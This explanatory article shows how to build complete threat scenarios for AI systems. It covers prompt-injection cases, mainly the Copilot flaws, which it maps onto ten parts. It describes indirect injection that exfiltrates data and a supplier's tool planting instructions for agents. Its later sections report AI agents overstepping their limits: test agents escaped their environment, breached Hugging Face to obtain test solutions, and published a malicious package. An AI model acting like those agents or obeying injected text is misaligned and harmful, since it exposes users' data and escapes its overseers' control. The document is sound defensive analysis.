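# What makes a threat scenario for an AI system complete

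## What is a threat scenario, and what are its ten parts?

A threat scenario describes how a threat could become real for one named system, from the actor who starts it to the loss and the recovery. Security teams have long written threat scenarios for payment websites, power grids and patient records, and they now write them for artificial intelligence (AI) systems too. They use them to compare dangers, choose defences and run exercises in which staff practise their response.

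The vocabulary of threat scenarios is older than AI systems, and it is inconsistent. Bodeau, McCollum and Fox (2018), in *Cyber Threat Modeling*, surveyed the field for the US Department of Homeland Security and found that methods define threat, attack and scenario differently because each rests on its own assumptions about where and why people will use it. They considered four ideas the minimum: an undesirable event, the actor or force that could cause it, a structured account of how such events could lead to harm, and the harm.

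### An assistant that reads the company's email

Suppose a company gives its accounts department an AI assistant that reads every message in the shared inbox, looks up the related invoices and contracts, drafts replies, and sends the routine ones without asking. Anyone with the address can write to the inbox. A stranger sends what looks like a supplier's query and adds text, meant for the assistant and not the staff, asking for copies of other suppliers' invoices.

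Four words describe different parts of this situation, and people often confuse them. The usual definitions come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mainly its 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. A *threat* is any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets, individuals or others through an information system. Here, the threat is that an outsider could use the assistant to extract the invoices. A threat need not be malicious, since NIST also counts human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as threat sources.

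A *vulnerability* is a weakness that such a source could exploit, whether in a procedure or in software. The accounts department has at least two. The assistant may act on text in a stranger's email as if a colleague had asked, and it may send email outside the company without anyone checking it.

*Risk* is a measure, typically based on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. NIST describes a common way to determine the likelihood, in which assessors estimate the chance that someone starts the event within a stated period and the chance that the event does harm once it has started, then combine the two. The company can't make either estimate with any confidence until it has a *threat scenario*, an account of what would have to happen between the email arriving and the invoices leaving.

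NIST considers threat scenarios useful because an attacker can reach some weaknesses only after exploiting others. For example, a stranger cannot use the assistant's permission to send mail unless the assistant also obeys the stranger's text. If the assistant obeys strangers but can only write drafts, it can usually do little harm. Each fault might look minor if listed separately. NIST therefore rates an analysis of how vulnerabilities work together above an analysis of each alone. It adds that a scenario is easier to explain to other people because it is a story.

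### The AI terms that the scenario needs

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text in response to its input. Its *context window* is all the input it processes at one time. For the accounts assistant, that would include the developer's standing instructions, the staff member's request, the stranger's email and any documents that seem relevant. In ordinary software, commands and data usually travel along separate paths. A language model blurs those paths because it can treat plain language as an instruction to carry out. *Complete AI threat modeling*, a Microsoft guidance page for developers, gives this as one of the main reasons older threat modelling methods fall short.

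*Retrieval* means that the system searches a store of documents and copies what it finds into the context window. *Memory* is information that the system saves in one session and puts back into the context window in a later one. *Tools* are functions outside the model that it can call, for example to query a database or send a message. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can cause actions. The accounts assistant is a simple agent.

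Six cyber agencies from five countries give a similar description in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They add planning to the list of components and warn that every component gives an attacker another way in. In one of their examples, which is close to the accounts inbox case, a malicious email gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. This class of attack is called *prompt injection*, which means placing instructions in a model's input so that it departs from what its operator or user intended. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the instructions arrive in content that the model reads, as they do here.

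### The ten parts

A complete scenario answers ten questions.

1. *Actor*: who starts it? The person, group, organisation or AI system whose actions start the scenario, with or without intent to harm.
2. *Access*: what does the actor have at the outset? Whatever the actor can reach, know and do before the first step.
3. *Entry surface*: where does the actor get in? The channel through which the actor's input first reaches the system.
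4. *Sequence*: what has to happen, and in what order? The steps from entry to loss, each with the condition it needs and the condition it creates.
5. *Boundary*: which limit does the attack have to cross? A point where a rule limits what data, instructions or authority may pass.
6. *Asset*: what can the scenario damage? Something of value, such as data, money, credentials, a service or a person's safety.
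7. *Consequence*: who loses what, and how much? The loss that follows from damage to the asset.
8. *Controls*: what stands in the way? The measures that prevent a step, detect it or limit its effect.
9. *Evidence*: how does anyone know? Feasibility evidence is the grounds for believing that the steps work against this system, and detection evidence is the records and alerts that the steps would leave behind.
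10. *Recovery*: how does the organisation get back to normal? The actions that end the actor's hold, restore the asset and confirm the restoration.

In a first draft for the accounts inbox, the actor might be a fraud gang that wants genuine invoices to imitate. The gang has little access. It knows the address and guesses that an assistant reads the mail, but it has no account at the company. The entry surface is the body of an incoming email. The assistant reads the email into its context window, treats the gang's text as an instruction, retrieves other suppliers' invoices and sends them out. The attack crosses two boundaries, one between outside content and the instructions the assistant should follow, and one between the company's systems and the outside world.

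The assets are the invoices and the bank details on them. The consequence may fall on the suppliers as well as the company, perhaps weeks later, when someone pays a convincing false invoice. One control would be a rule that staff must approve any message to a new address. A trial on a copy of the assistant could provide the feasibility evidence, and logs of sent mail and tool calls could provide the detection evidence. Recovery would include blocking the sender, deleting anything the assistant saved from the email, warning the suppliers and checking that no more invoices are being sent, but it could not retrieve the copies already sent.

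Vulnerabilities belong to the sequence, so they are not a separate item in this list. Each of the company's two weaknesses appears there as a condition that a particular step needs, so the reader can see where it matters.

### Three published templates

The shortest of the three is the *threat scenario* entry in NIST's online glossary, which defines the term as "a set of discrete threat events", associated with one or more threat sources and "partially ordered in time". A partial order means that some events must come before others, while the rest can happen in any order. The gang's email has to arrive before the assistant can read it, but the gang may open its receiving mailbox before or after writing the email. A footnote in the 2012 guide omits "partially" and requires that the events "result in adverse effects". Under the glossary's definition, a chain of events that harms nobody would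 still count as a threat scenario.

The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Threat Profile Development Guide*, written for energy companies, has a much fuller form with nine data elements: a title and description; the targeted function and its assets; potential impacts; resilience and cybersecurity priorities; tactics, techniques and procedures (the attacker's actions); vulnerabilities; key controls; potential actors; and potential motives.

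The third template comes from the FAIR Institute, which promotes a method for quantifying cyber risk. *A FAIR Taxonomy for Cyber Risk Scenarios* (Goyal, Scott and Tucker, 2025) joins four elements in one sentence: a threat impacts an asset via a method, causing one or more effects. For the accounts inbox, that gives something like "a fraud gang impacts supplier invoices via instructions in an email, causing a loss of confidentiality". The sentence works well for a board, and the paper recommends it as a replacement for entries that name only a worry, such as phishing.

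| Part | NIST glossary | Department of Energy | Goyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Threat source | Potential actors; potential motives | Threat, including intent |
| Access | Absent | Inside vulnerabilities and the attacker's actions | Partly inside threat, through types of insider |
| Entry surface | Absent | Inside the attacker's actions and vulnerabilities | Inside method |
| Sequence | Threat events in partial order | Tactics, techniques and procedures | Method, without steps |
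| Boundary | Absent | Inside vulnerabilities and key controls | Absent |
| Asset | Absent | Targeted function and related assets | Asset |
| Consequence | Absent, though the 2012 footnote requires harm | Potential impacts; resilience and cybersecurity priorities | Effect |
| Controls | Absent | Key controls, current and planned | Outside the sentence, as a question for the analyst |
| Evidence | Absent | Inside the attacker's actions and key controls | Absent |
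| Recovery | Absent | Inside key controls and potential impacts | Absent |

All three definitions include an actor and some account of what the actor does, but only NIST's includes the order of events in time. The other two both include an asset and a consequence. The definitions differ on the remaining parts, and the ones they most often leave out are access, boundary, evidence and recovery.

Access is easy to overlook when the actor has a familiar name. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) covers agents that hold real authority, such as a mailbox or a payment key. Its adversary can write an email body, a web page or a support ticket, but cannot touch the tools, the software framework or the policy. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches to clear the firewall logs as well. Both attackers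 work by giving text to a model, but far more people could attempt the first attack, because it requires only an email address, while the second requires a place inside the organisation. Writing "cybercriminals" or "insiders" in an actor field gives only a rough idea of how many people could try.

None of the three has a field for the boundary. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, places a trust boundary wherever content, authority or state moves between parties with different levels of trust or privilege. Its list for agents includes outside content entering the context window, memory passing into a new session and an agent calling a tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* puts the tools and the agent's runtime software inside the trusted area and the language model outside it, because the text the model reads may come from an attacker. A boundary field requires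 the scenario's author to decide where the boundary is in the system being described.

The energy guide shows where such information goes when it has no field of its own. In one of its worked examples, an attacker steals a maintenance firm's login details and uses them to reach the gas network controllers of a fictional gas and electricity company. The example lists the missing second login check under vulnerabilities, and the boundary between the controllers and the internet under planned controls, because the company still has to build it. The attacker's actions include reports of similar attacks elsewhere, which are a kind of feasibility evidence. They also include a gap in detection, since company policy does not require anyone to investigate remote connections from unexpected addresses.

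Recovery is treated in much the same way. The Department of Energy reasonably counts response plans, backups and insurance as controls that limit impact, but listing a backup as a control does little to show who will restore what, or how long it will take. In the guide's ransomware example, the months of restoration work appear as an expense under potential impacts. Detection evidence should also have its own line, because a company can keep logs that don't reveal an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attacker who inherits a purchasing agent's excessive privileges through a compromised tool, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity. The audit logs look legitimate, so an entry that reads "logging: yes" would be true of that company but falsely reassuring.

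The ten-part list is a synthesis. None of these templates prescribes exactly these ten parts, and their publishers don't present the templates as fixed. The Department of Energy calls its elements examples and says an organisation may not need all of them, and the 2012 NIST guide sets no specific requirements for formality or level of detail. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025; ERM is enterprise risk management) builds a risk scenario from asset, threat, vulnerability and consequence, which is nearly the FAIR list, with vulnerability in place of method.

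*Threat Evaluation Working Group* (2021), from a supply-chain task force under the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a form that separates more of the parts. It puts source, vulnerability, event and outcome under the scenario, likelihood and impact under the risk, and controls in a third block for mitigation. This has some merit because it stops an author from softening the account of an attack with defences that nobody has built yet. The separation is harder to maintain for an AI agent. If the accounts assistant needs approval before it writes to a new address, that rule is a control, but the last step of the sequence also depends on the rule being absent.

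## Why is "prompt injection" not yet a scenario?

A company might enter the accounts inbox problem in its list of risks as "prompt injection". The label would be correct, but it would cover only one step of the draft scenario. It would leave out the rest, from the fraud gang to the suppliers' bank details, and nobody could work out those details from the label alone.

### How the term grew

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a sentence that contained an instruction, and GPT-3 followed the instruction instead of translating it. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) treated this as a security problem because developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed.

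The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use SQL, a language for querying databases. If a website builds a query by pasting in a visitor's text, the visitor can type something that the database will run as a command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately. Willison hoped for a similar defence for language models. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he had no reliable defence. In April 2023 he added to the original post that the parameterised approach looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time.

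The damage in those first weeks was slight. A recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work, and strangers soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. This embarrassed the startup, but the bot had no private files to leak.

By 2026 people were using "prompt injection" for attacks that steal mail, spy through a video call or run programs on someone else's computer. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) call the term a catch-all and argue that using it this way makes three changes in the attacks hard to see. The attacks can now outlast the conversation they began in, spread to other systems and have effects in the physical world. The paper uses "prompt injection" only for the first of seven attack stages, which ends once the attacker's text is in the context window, and calls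 the malicious prompts "promptware".

Their narrow definition is useful because it leaves room to ask what happened next. The new word, "promptware", helps less because it covers spyware, data theft and cryptocurrency theft. In a list of risks, it would be about as uninformative as "prompt injection".

Brodt and colleagues also object to the comparison with SQL injection because it understates the danger. SQL injection usually harms a database, they write, while the reach of a prompt injection depends on the permissions and tools of the application around the model. In December 2025, David C raised a different objection on behalf of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Parameterised queries can properly fix SQL injection, but prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix because a language model has no boundary between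 instructions and data inside its context window. A team that believes the analogy may buy a filter and assume the problem is solved.

The NCSC objection seems the stronger of the two. David C notes that SQL injection can also let an attacker run code on the database server, so the difference in reach is less clear-cut than Brodt and colleagues suggest.

David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, but David C argues that with a language model, the designer should assume the trick will sometimes work and limit the damage. The impact is then the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, so nobody can state the consequence of a prompt injection without looking at the deployment.

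### One instruction in three deployments

Suppose a document contains a hidden instruction, meant for any AI model that reads it, to find passwords and send them to an outside address. The instruction and the model are the same in each case below.

In the first case, the model runs a chatbot on a company's help page, with no tools and only plain-text answers. A customer pastes in the document and asks for a summary. The model may well obey the hidden sentence, but it can search only the conversation and the developer's standing instructions, and it can't send anything elsewhere. The likely result is a strange answer. At worst, the chatbot asks the customer to type in a password or repeats one that a developer left in the instructions. The obvious precaution is to keep secrets out of the instructions. Requiring staff to approve outgoing messages wouldn't help, because the chatbot can't send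 any.

The model could instead run in an assistant that can search an employee's private mail, with an application that automatically loads images and links from outside. The document arrives as an email. This time the model can find a password in an old message and write it into a web address, and the application sends the password out by loading that address. The company could stop the application from loading outside addresses. It could also follow a rule that David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model processing someone's text has only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the rest of the mailbox.

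A coding agent, by contrast, reads the document in a project folder on a developer's computer, where it can run commands. Brodt and colleagues list remote code execution, in which an outsider runs programs on the victim's machine, as one outcome of prompt injection, but a footnote limits it to applications with such command-line tools. The agent could collect access keys from configuration files and send them out with a command, so blocking links in the chat window would barely help. It could also alter the code, which might then harm the company's customers. The useful measures here are to run the agent on an isolated machine without real keys, tightly limit its network access, and require a person's approval for unusual commands.

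| | Chatbot without tools | Assistant with private mail and outside links | Coding agent with commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Main asset | Customers' trust; any secret in the instructions | Mail and its contents | Access keys, source code, the computer |
| Likely consequence | A misleading or embarrassing answer | Disclosure of private information | Theft of keys, altered software, harm to other systems |
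| Useful control | Keep secrets out of the instructions | Block automatic loading; restrict what strangers' text can reach | Isolate the machine; limit the network; approve unusual commands |

A test of the model alone would miss most of this. If the model obeyed the hidden sentence in one trial out of ten, a tester might report that same rate for all three products, and a manager might give them the same priority. But the rate only measures how often the model obeys, and the coding agent is dangerous because of what happens after that.

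### The same fault in older risk lists

Security teams wrote labels instead of scenarios long before they had to deal with language models. Goyal and colleagues complain that most risk register entries have generic titles such as "network intrusion", and that an entry often begins as an audit finding, a failed control or a newly discovered weakness. They compare five weak statements with stronger ones.

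One weak statement is "Phishing is a big risk to our organization." In the stronger version, cybercriminals use phishing to take over a business email account and steal company funds by fraud. "Weak passwords could lead to account compromise" becomes an unskilled attacker who uses automated tools to guess a password, gets into executives' email archives, and exposes the company's strategy. A vague worry about outside vendors becomes a state-backed espionage group that plants malicious software updates in a supplier management platform, disrupting production and exposing contracts. In the other two pairs, "data breaches" becomes a disgruntled employee who takes trade secrets, and "ransomware" becomes a gang that halts billing and demands payment.

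The stronger statements contain facts that the weak ones don't imply. Phishing could just as easily have led to ransomware or stolen research, so someone had to decide that the company's cash was the thing to worry about. The weak statements are also hard to compare, because phishing is a method, a weak password is a vulnerability, a data breach is an effect and a vendor is a possible starting point for an attack. A single attack could involve all four, so a company that ranks them as separate risks may count the same loss four times.

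"Prompt injection is a big risk to our organisation" has the same fault as the phishing statement. The FAIR sentence for the accounts inbox corrects the fault for that system, but it would not fit the help-page chatbot. The chatbot's sentence would need a different asset and effect, and an author who tried to write it might find little to name as either.

### What labels are good for

Labels are still useful. A developer who has read about an attack on one product can use its name to search for similar attacks on others. Researchers can use labels to count incidents, and a team starting from nothing can use them as a list of things to check.

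The best-known list for large language models (LLMs) is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) first published in 2023. According to SC Media, the 2026 edition puts prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs. The remaining seven, in order, are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the search layer behind retrieval, and improper handling of the model's output. An appendix maps the ten risks to nine other security frameworks, so a team can find the entry that matches an OWASP label in a catalogue it already uses.

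For the 2026 edition of its LLM Top 10, OWASP checked its experts' opinions against incident data for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. A vote of practitioners made up three-quarters of each entry's weight, and the incident data made up one-quarter.

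Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer clean exploits reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record.

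How people classify incidents may explain part of the gap. EchoLeak, for example, is a flaw that let an outside email draw private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. Its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, is titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and the summary lists the cause as "Ai command injection". Neither contains the words "prompt injection". Someone counting by title would file the flaw under disclosure, even though the summary would probably lead a reader to file it under injection.

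Ravia (2025) argues in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that more precise labels would help. Ravia's team found the EchoLeak flaw and proposed the name "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia bases the argument on the older example of "buffer overflow", which was an accurate name for a family of memory errors, but engineers needed the narrower term "stack overflow" before they could build a defence specific to stack overflows.

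Willison (2025) replied that the pattern was not new and hardly needed its own term. He proposed instead a test for what he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which a system is exposed if it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. This is closer to a scenario than either label because it is about how the system is deployed. The help-page chatbot lacks two of the three elements, while the mail assistant and the coding agent have all of them. The test still doesn't cover how valuable the data is or who might want it.

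OWASP intends its list to help people set priorities, and a team that knows nothing yet about its own system can reasonably use the order as a first guess about where to look. OWASP (2026) describes the new incident data as a way to refine that order. But the list ranks categories across a whole industry, so the owner of a help-page chatbot can't tell from it whether prompt injection matters more there than a wrong answer about refunds. Prompt injection may well matter less in that deployment. To rank the two, the owner has to know what each could damage and what already guards against it.

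### EchoLeak under the ten headings

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot, is a good case to write out because both its discoverers and outside researchers have described it. Copilot searches an employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history to answer questions. Aim Labs, then part of the security company Aim Security, reported the vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral later set out the attacker's position and the timeline in *EchoLeak* (2025), but they rely heavily on Aim's account, so their paper adds little independent confirmation.

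1. *Actor.* This is blank in the public record. Nobody outside the research team is known to have used the attack, and the catalogue entry includes an assessment by CISA, dated 14 June 2025, that lists exploitation as "none". The author of a scenario has to assume an actor. An extortion gang would be reasonable, since Ravia mentions extortion as a possible use and such a gang could profit from almost any confidential material. A rival company looking for one particular contract would need more luck, or more knowledge of the target.

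2. *Access.* The actor needed an employee's email address and a server to receive the data. Reddy and Gujral specify that the attacker had no account at the company and couldn't put questions to Copilot. They also assume that the message would get past ordinary spam filters, because it was plain text with no malicious attachment. The researchers managed without knowing how Copilot's search engine chose its results.

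3. *Entry surface.* The attacker's text came in through the body of an incoming email. Copilot could find it by searching the mailbox, whether or not the employee had opened it.

4. *Sequence.* The email reaches the mailbox. Later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The model follows the attacker's text and places confidential details in a web address within its answer. The employee's application then loads that address automatically, which delivers the details to the attacker. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. The employee does have to use Copilot, though, and ask something that brings up the email.

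5. *Boundary.* The attack crossed from outside email into the company's own information when a stranger's message determined what Copilot did with internal data. It then crossed from the company's Microsoft environment to the internet.

6. *Asset.* Anything in Copilot's context window was at risk, including earlier conversation, retrieved files and messages, and the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot could retrieve only what the employee had permission to see, so an attack on a finance director would usually expose more than an attack on a trainee. Ravia writes of compromised data "integrity", but the attack copied information without changing it, so the loss was one of confidentiality.

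7. *Consequence.* The type of loss is known, but its size is blank, since Ravia reports Microsoft's confirmation that no customers were affected. Severity scores can't fill the gap. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), drawing on the US National Vulnerability Database, gives it 7.5, which counts as high. Both numbers describe the flaw in Microsoft's product. A law firm would have to add what its clients could lose if their correspondence became public.

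8. *Controls.* Four of Microsoft's controls failed. A classifier should have caught injected instructions before they reached the model. A filter should have removed outside links from Copilot's answers. A browser rule, the content security policy, should have stopped the page from loading images from unapproved sites. Copilot's habit of citing its sources should have drawn the employee's attention to the strange email. Ravia adds that, as far as the team knew, no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack, so customers depended on Microsoft for the repair.

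9. *Evidence.* The feasibility evidence is strong for the product as it stood in early 2025, because the researchers had a working demonstration against Copilot itself. Ravia reports that the email came up when users asked about various topics, but gives no success rate. The detection evidence is mostly blank. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image. Ravia passes on Microsoft's assurance about customers without describing how Microsoft checked, so a company can't infer from it that its own logs would have revealed the theft.

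10. *Recovery.* Only the repair of the product is on record. Reddy and Gujral date the first remedial work to April 2025 and the full fix to May, when Microsoft changed its own servers and customers had to do nothing. There is no known victim, so the recovery of a victim company has to be assumed. It would probably have to delete the email, establish what Copilot had retrieved when it gave the affected answer, change any exposed passwords and warn the people whose data had gone. If it kept no record of Copilot's answers and sources, it might never find out what it had lost.

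The details EchoLeak leaves out matter when someone uses it to argue for a budget. The case proves that a stranger's email could get private data out of a widely used assistant. It gives no figure for how often criminals would try this or what a theft would cost a particular company. A scenario should label the extortion gang and the recovery plan as assumptions, so that readers don't trust them as much as the demonstration.

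### What later Copilot disclosures changed

Researchers disclosed several more attacks on Copilot products in 2026. Most would fit under the same label, but they differ from EchoLeak in particular parts of the scenario.

SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed in June, had a different entry surface. The Next Web reports that the attack began with a crafted link on a genuine Microsoft address and needed one click. Training employees to distrust unfamiliar web addresses would therefore have done little to prevent it. The material at risk was much the same, though Varonis also mentions security codes in the victim's mail, in an account republished by the Cloud Security Alliance.

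An attack on Copilot in Word had a different consequence. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* describes a demonstration in which a researcher named Måløy used hidden text to make Copilot halve every financial figure in a draft quarterly report. Copilot also copied the hidden text into the new document, where it could affect the next one. The asset at risk is the accuracy of the company's documents. Blocking outgoing data would not protect it, and recovery would mean finding every affected copy.

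CoSnitch, another Varonis discovery, made recovery harder in a different way. It mainly affected the consumer version of Copilot, and Microsoft fixed it in August. An attacker could plant instructions in the assistant's memory, and TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Copilot, il bug CoSnitch svelato dall’assistente stesso* reports that changing the password or revoking the login did not automatically remove them. A recovery plan written for EchoLeak would not have covered this, because EchoLeak did not depend on anything Copilot had saved.

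On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, disclosed the three attacks that most closely resemble it, under the name ReLeak. Each again began with an email that Copilot read while handling an ordinary request. Microsoft's classifier failed again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the researchers concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress. They knew of no affected customers. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Microsoft received the reports between 29 July and 20 August and released the fixes between 17 September and 15 November.

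ReLeak used new ways to get data out of Copilot. Two of the attacks used Microsoft services that fetch outside content automatically, and the third used the supposedly isolated area where Copilot runs code. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* explains that the rule on loading images applies only to the browser, so it had no effect on services running elsewhere. A company that had written out EchoLeak as a full scenario could have kept most of it and replaced the last step and its controls. An entry reading "prompt injection, fixed May 2025" would not have given anyone a reason to ask how else data could leave Copilot.

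## Who acts, and what access do they have?

The public record of EchoLeak does not specify an actor, but the choice of actor affects most of the other fields in a scenario. An extortion gang would take whatever it could threaten to publish, while a rival company might stop once it had one contract.

Goyal and colleagues list ten types of actor: cybercriminals, nation-state actors, privileged insiders, non-privileged insiders, AI agents, hacktivists, cyber terrorists, "script kiddies" (beginners who use other people's tools), competitors and disgruntled employees. The list is a useful start, but it sorts people by several criteria at once. "Hacktivist" describes a motive, "privileged insider" a position and "script kiddie" a level of skill, so one person can belong to several types. For example, the paper lists DarkSide, the gang behind the Colonial Pipeline attack, under cyber terrorists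 but notes that it was after money.

A scenario therefore needs three more facts about its actor. The *aim* is what the actor would count as success. *Resources* are the skill, money, time and tools available, and *persistence* is how long the actor will keep trying after a failure. The fraud gang in the accounts inbox example wants genuine invoices to imitate. It needs little more than a mailbox and someone who can write a plausible business email, and it will probably move on to another company if the attempt fails. A state espionage service that wants one defence supplier's contracts might keep trying for a year. A control that only slows the attack could be enough against the gang but nearly useless against the espionage service.

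### How precise should the actor be?

Goyal and colleagues think that "cyber threat actor" is often too vague a description of an attacker and that "APT X" is often too precise. APT stands for advanced persistent threat, and security companies number the groups they track, such as APT29, a Russian state-sponsored group. Goyal and colleagues advise that an organisation with a mature risk programme can be more precise.

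A more practical test is whether the name changes anything else in the scenario. If a hospital has evidence that one gang steals patient records through a particular supplier's software, naming that gang adds a sequence of steps and a set of useful controls. In the accounts inbox scenario, a name would add nothing, because any fraud gang could send the email. It would also make the danger look smaller, since the chance that one particular gang emails the company this year is lower than the chance that some gang does.

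Some scenarios have two actors, one who means harm and one who makes a mistake. In the FAIR paper's example, a criminal's phishing message leads a privileged insider to grant the criminal extra privileges. Goyal and colleagues recommend naming the criminal as the threat and treating the insider as part of the method. By this rule, the gang is still the actor in the accounts inbox scenario, even if a clerk approves the message that carries the invoices out by mistake. That should stop the company from recording one loss twice, once as fraud and once as staff error. But an author who treats the clerk as part of the method may forget to record the clerk's permissions, which largely determine how much the gang can get.

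### Actors who are not attackers

The FAIR rule assumes that somebody is malicious, but in three cases from 2026, nobody has shown that anyone was. The FAIR list partly covers these cases. It counts vendors and careless staff among non-privileged insiders and has a type for AI agents, but it describes the agents as systems that people can use maliciously. A team that works through a list of attackers could easily miss all three cases.

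The actor can be a supplier. In early December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had begun to answer ordinary queries with instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions were to send back the computer's login name, its public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions and tools. The developer's queries required none of this information. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent these responses and said they were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests. It promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts.

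Several points remain unproven. The developer sent nothing back, no other agent is known to have done so, and the company has not disclosed whether it received any data. Request rates don't fully explain the response, because the developer could get the same one with a single request. Most of the technical checks were run on one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

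Suppliers belong in the actor field for any company whose agents use outside services. A supplier can reach the customer's agent without breaking in, because the agent queries the supplier's service and reads whatever comes back. The customer could lose confidential information even if the supplier has a legitimate aim, such as detecting abuse. Checking that the response came from the supplier wouldn't prevent this, because the response is authentic.

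**An employee.** In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which relies on reporting by The Information, says that an employee then followed the advice, which exposed a large amount of data to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. The exposure lasted more than two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled", which is compatible with the reported exposure because people can have access to data without misusing it.

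The FAIR rule gives no guidance here because there are two accidental actors and no malicious one. The employee seems the better choice for the actor field, with the agent's answer as a step in the sequence. Bad advice from a colleague could have led to the same mistake, and a second check on changes to data access would help in both cases. An author who named the agent might think only of restricting it. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent had needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output.

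**An AI agent can act with no attacker behind it.** In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. At the time, the company knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know which model it used, and it was still checking whether the agents had touched customers' data.

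Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could exploit software vulnerabilities. For the test, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents left their test environment and looked for the test's solutions at Hugging Face.

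The agents ran code on 41 production machines that process datasets and accessed private repositories and credentials, according to SC Media's summary of an OWASP review of the quarter's incidents. The damage to customers looks more limited. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face identified only five customer datasets that the agents had accessed, all apparently related to the test or a similar one. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches. On 28 July OpenAI said that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services, and that it was still notifying service owners. On 26 August OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports with more detail, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack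 on Hugging Face*.

Someone writing the scenario on 16 July would reasonably have named a criminal or state-backed group with good AI tools as the actor, and would have expected extortion or the sale of customer data. The agents were actually trying to get the answers to a test, which explains why they opened so few customer files. But their access was just as wide as a criminal's would have been. They had credentials that could have opened other systems, and Hugging Face had to revoke them whatever the reason for taking them.

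The case also doesn't fit well into either kind of intent that Goyal and colleagues define, malicious (acting purposefully to inflict harm) or accidental (causing harm unwittingly). The agents' intrusion was hardly accidental, but harming Hugging Face was not part of the task OpenAI had set. "To obtain the test solutions" is a more useful entry for intent than "malicious" or "accidental".

Bruce Schneier asked in Schneier on Security why OpenAI faced no charges under US computer crime law, and compared the case with the Morris Worm, another experiment that escaped. A threat scenario should record that OpenAI chose the task and the safeguards, because people can change those before the next test. It doesn't have to establish who is liable.

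SC Media describes a second case of this kind from the same review. During an evaluation, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The agent then used credentials exposed on one of those systems to enter a security vendor's infrastructure.

### What the actor knows, and what the actor can reach

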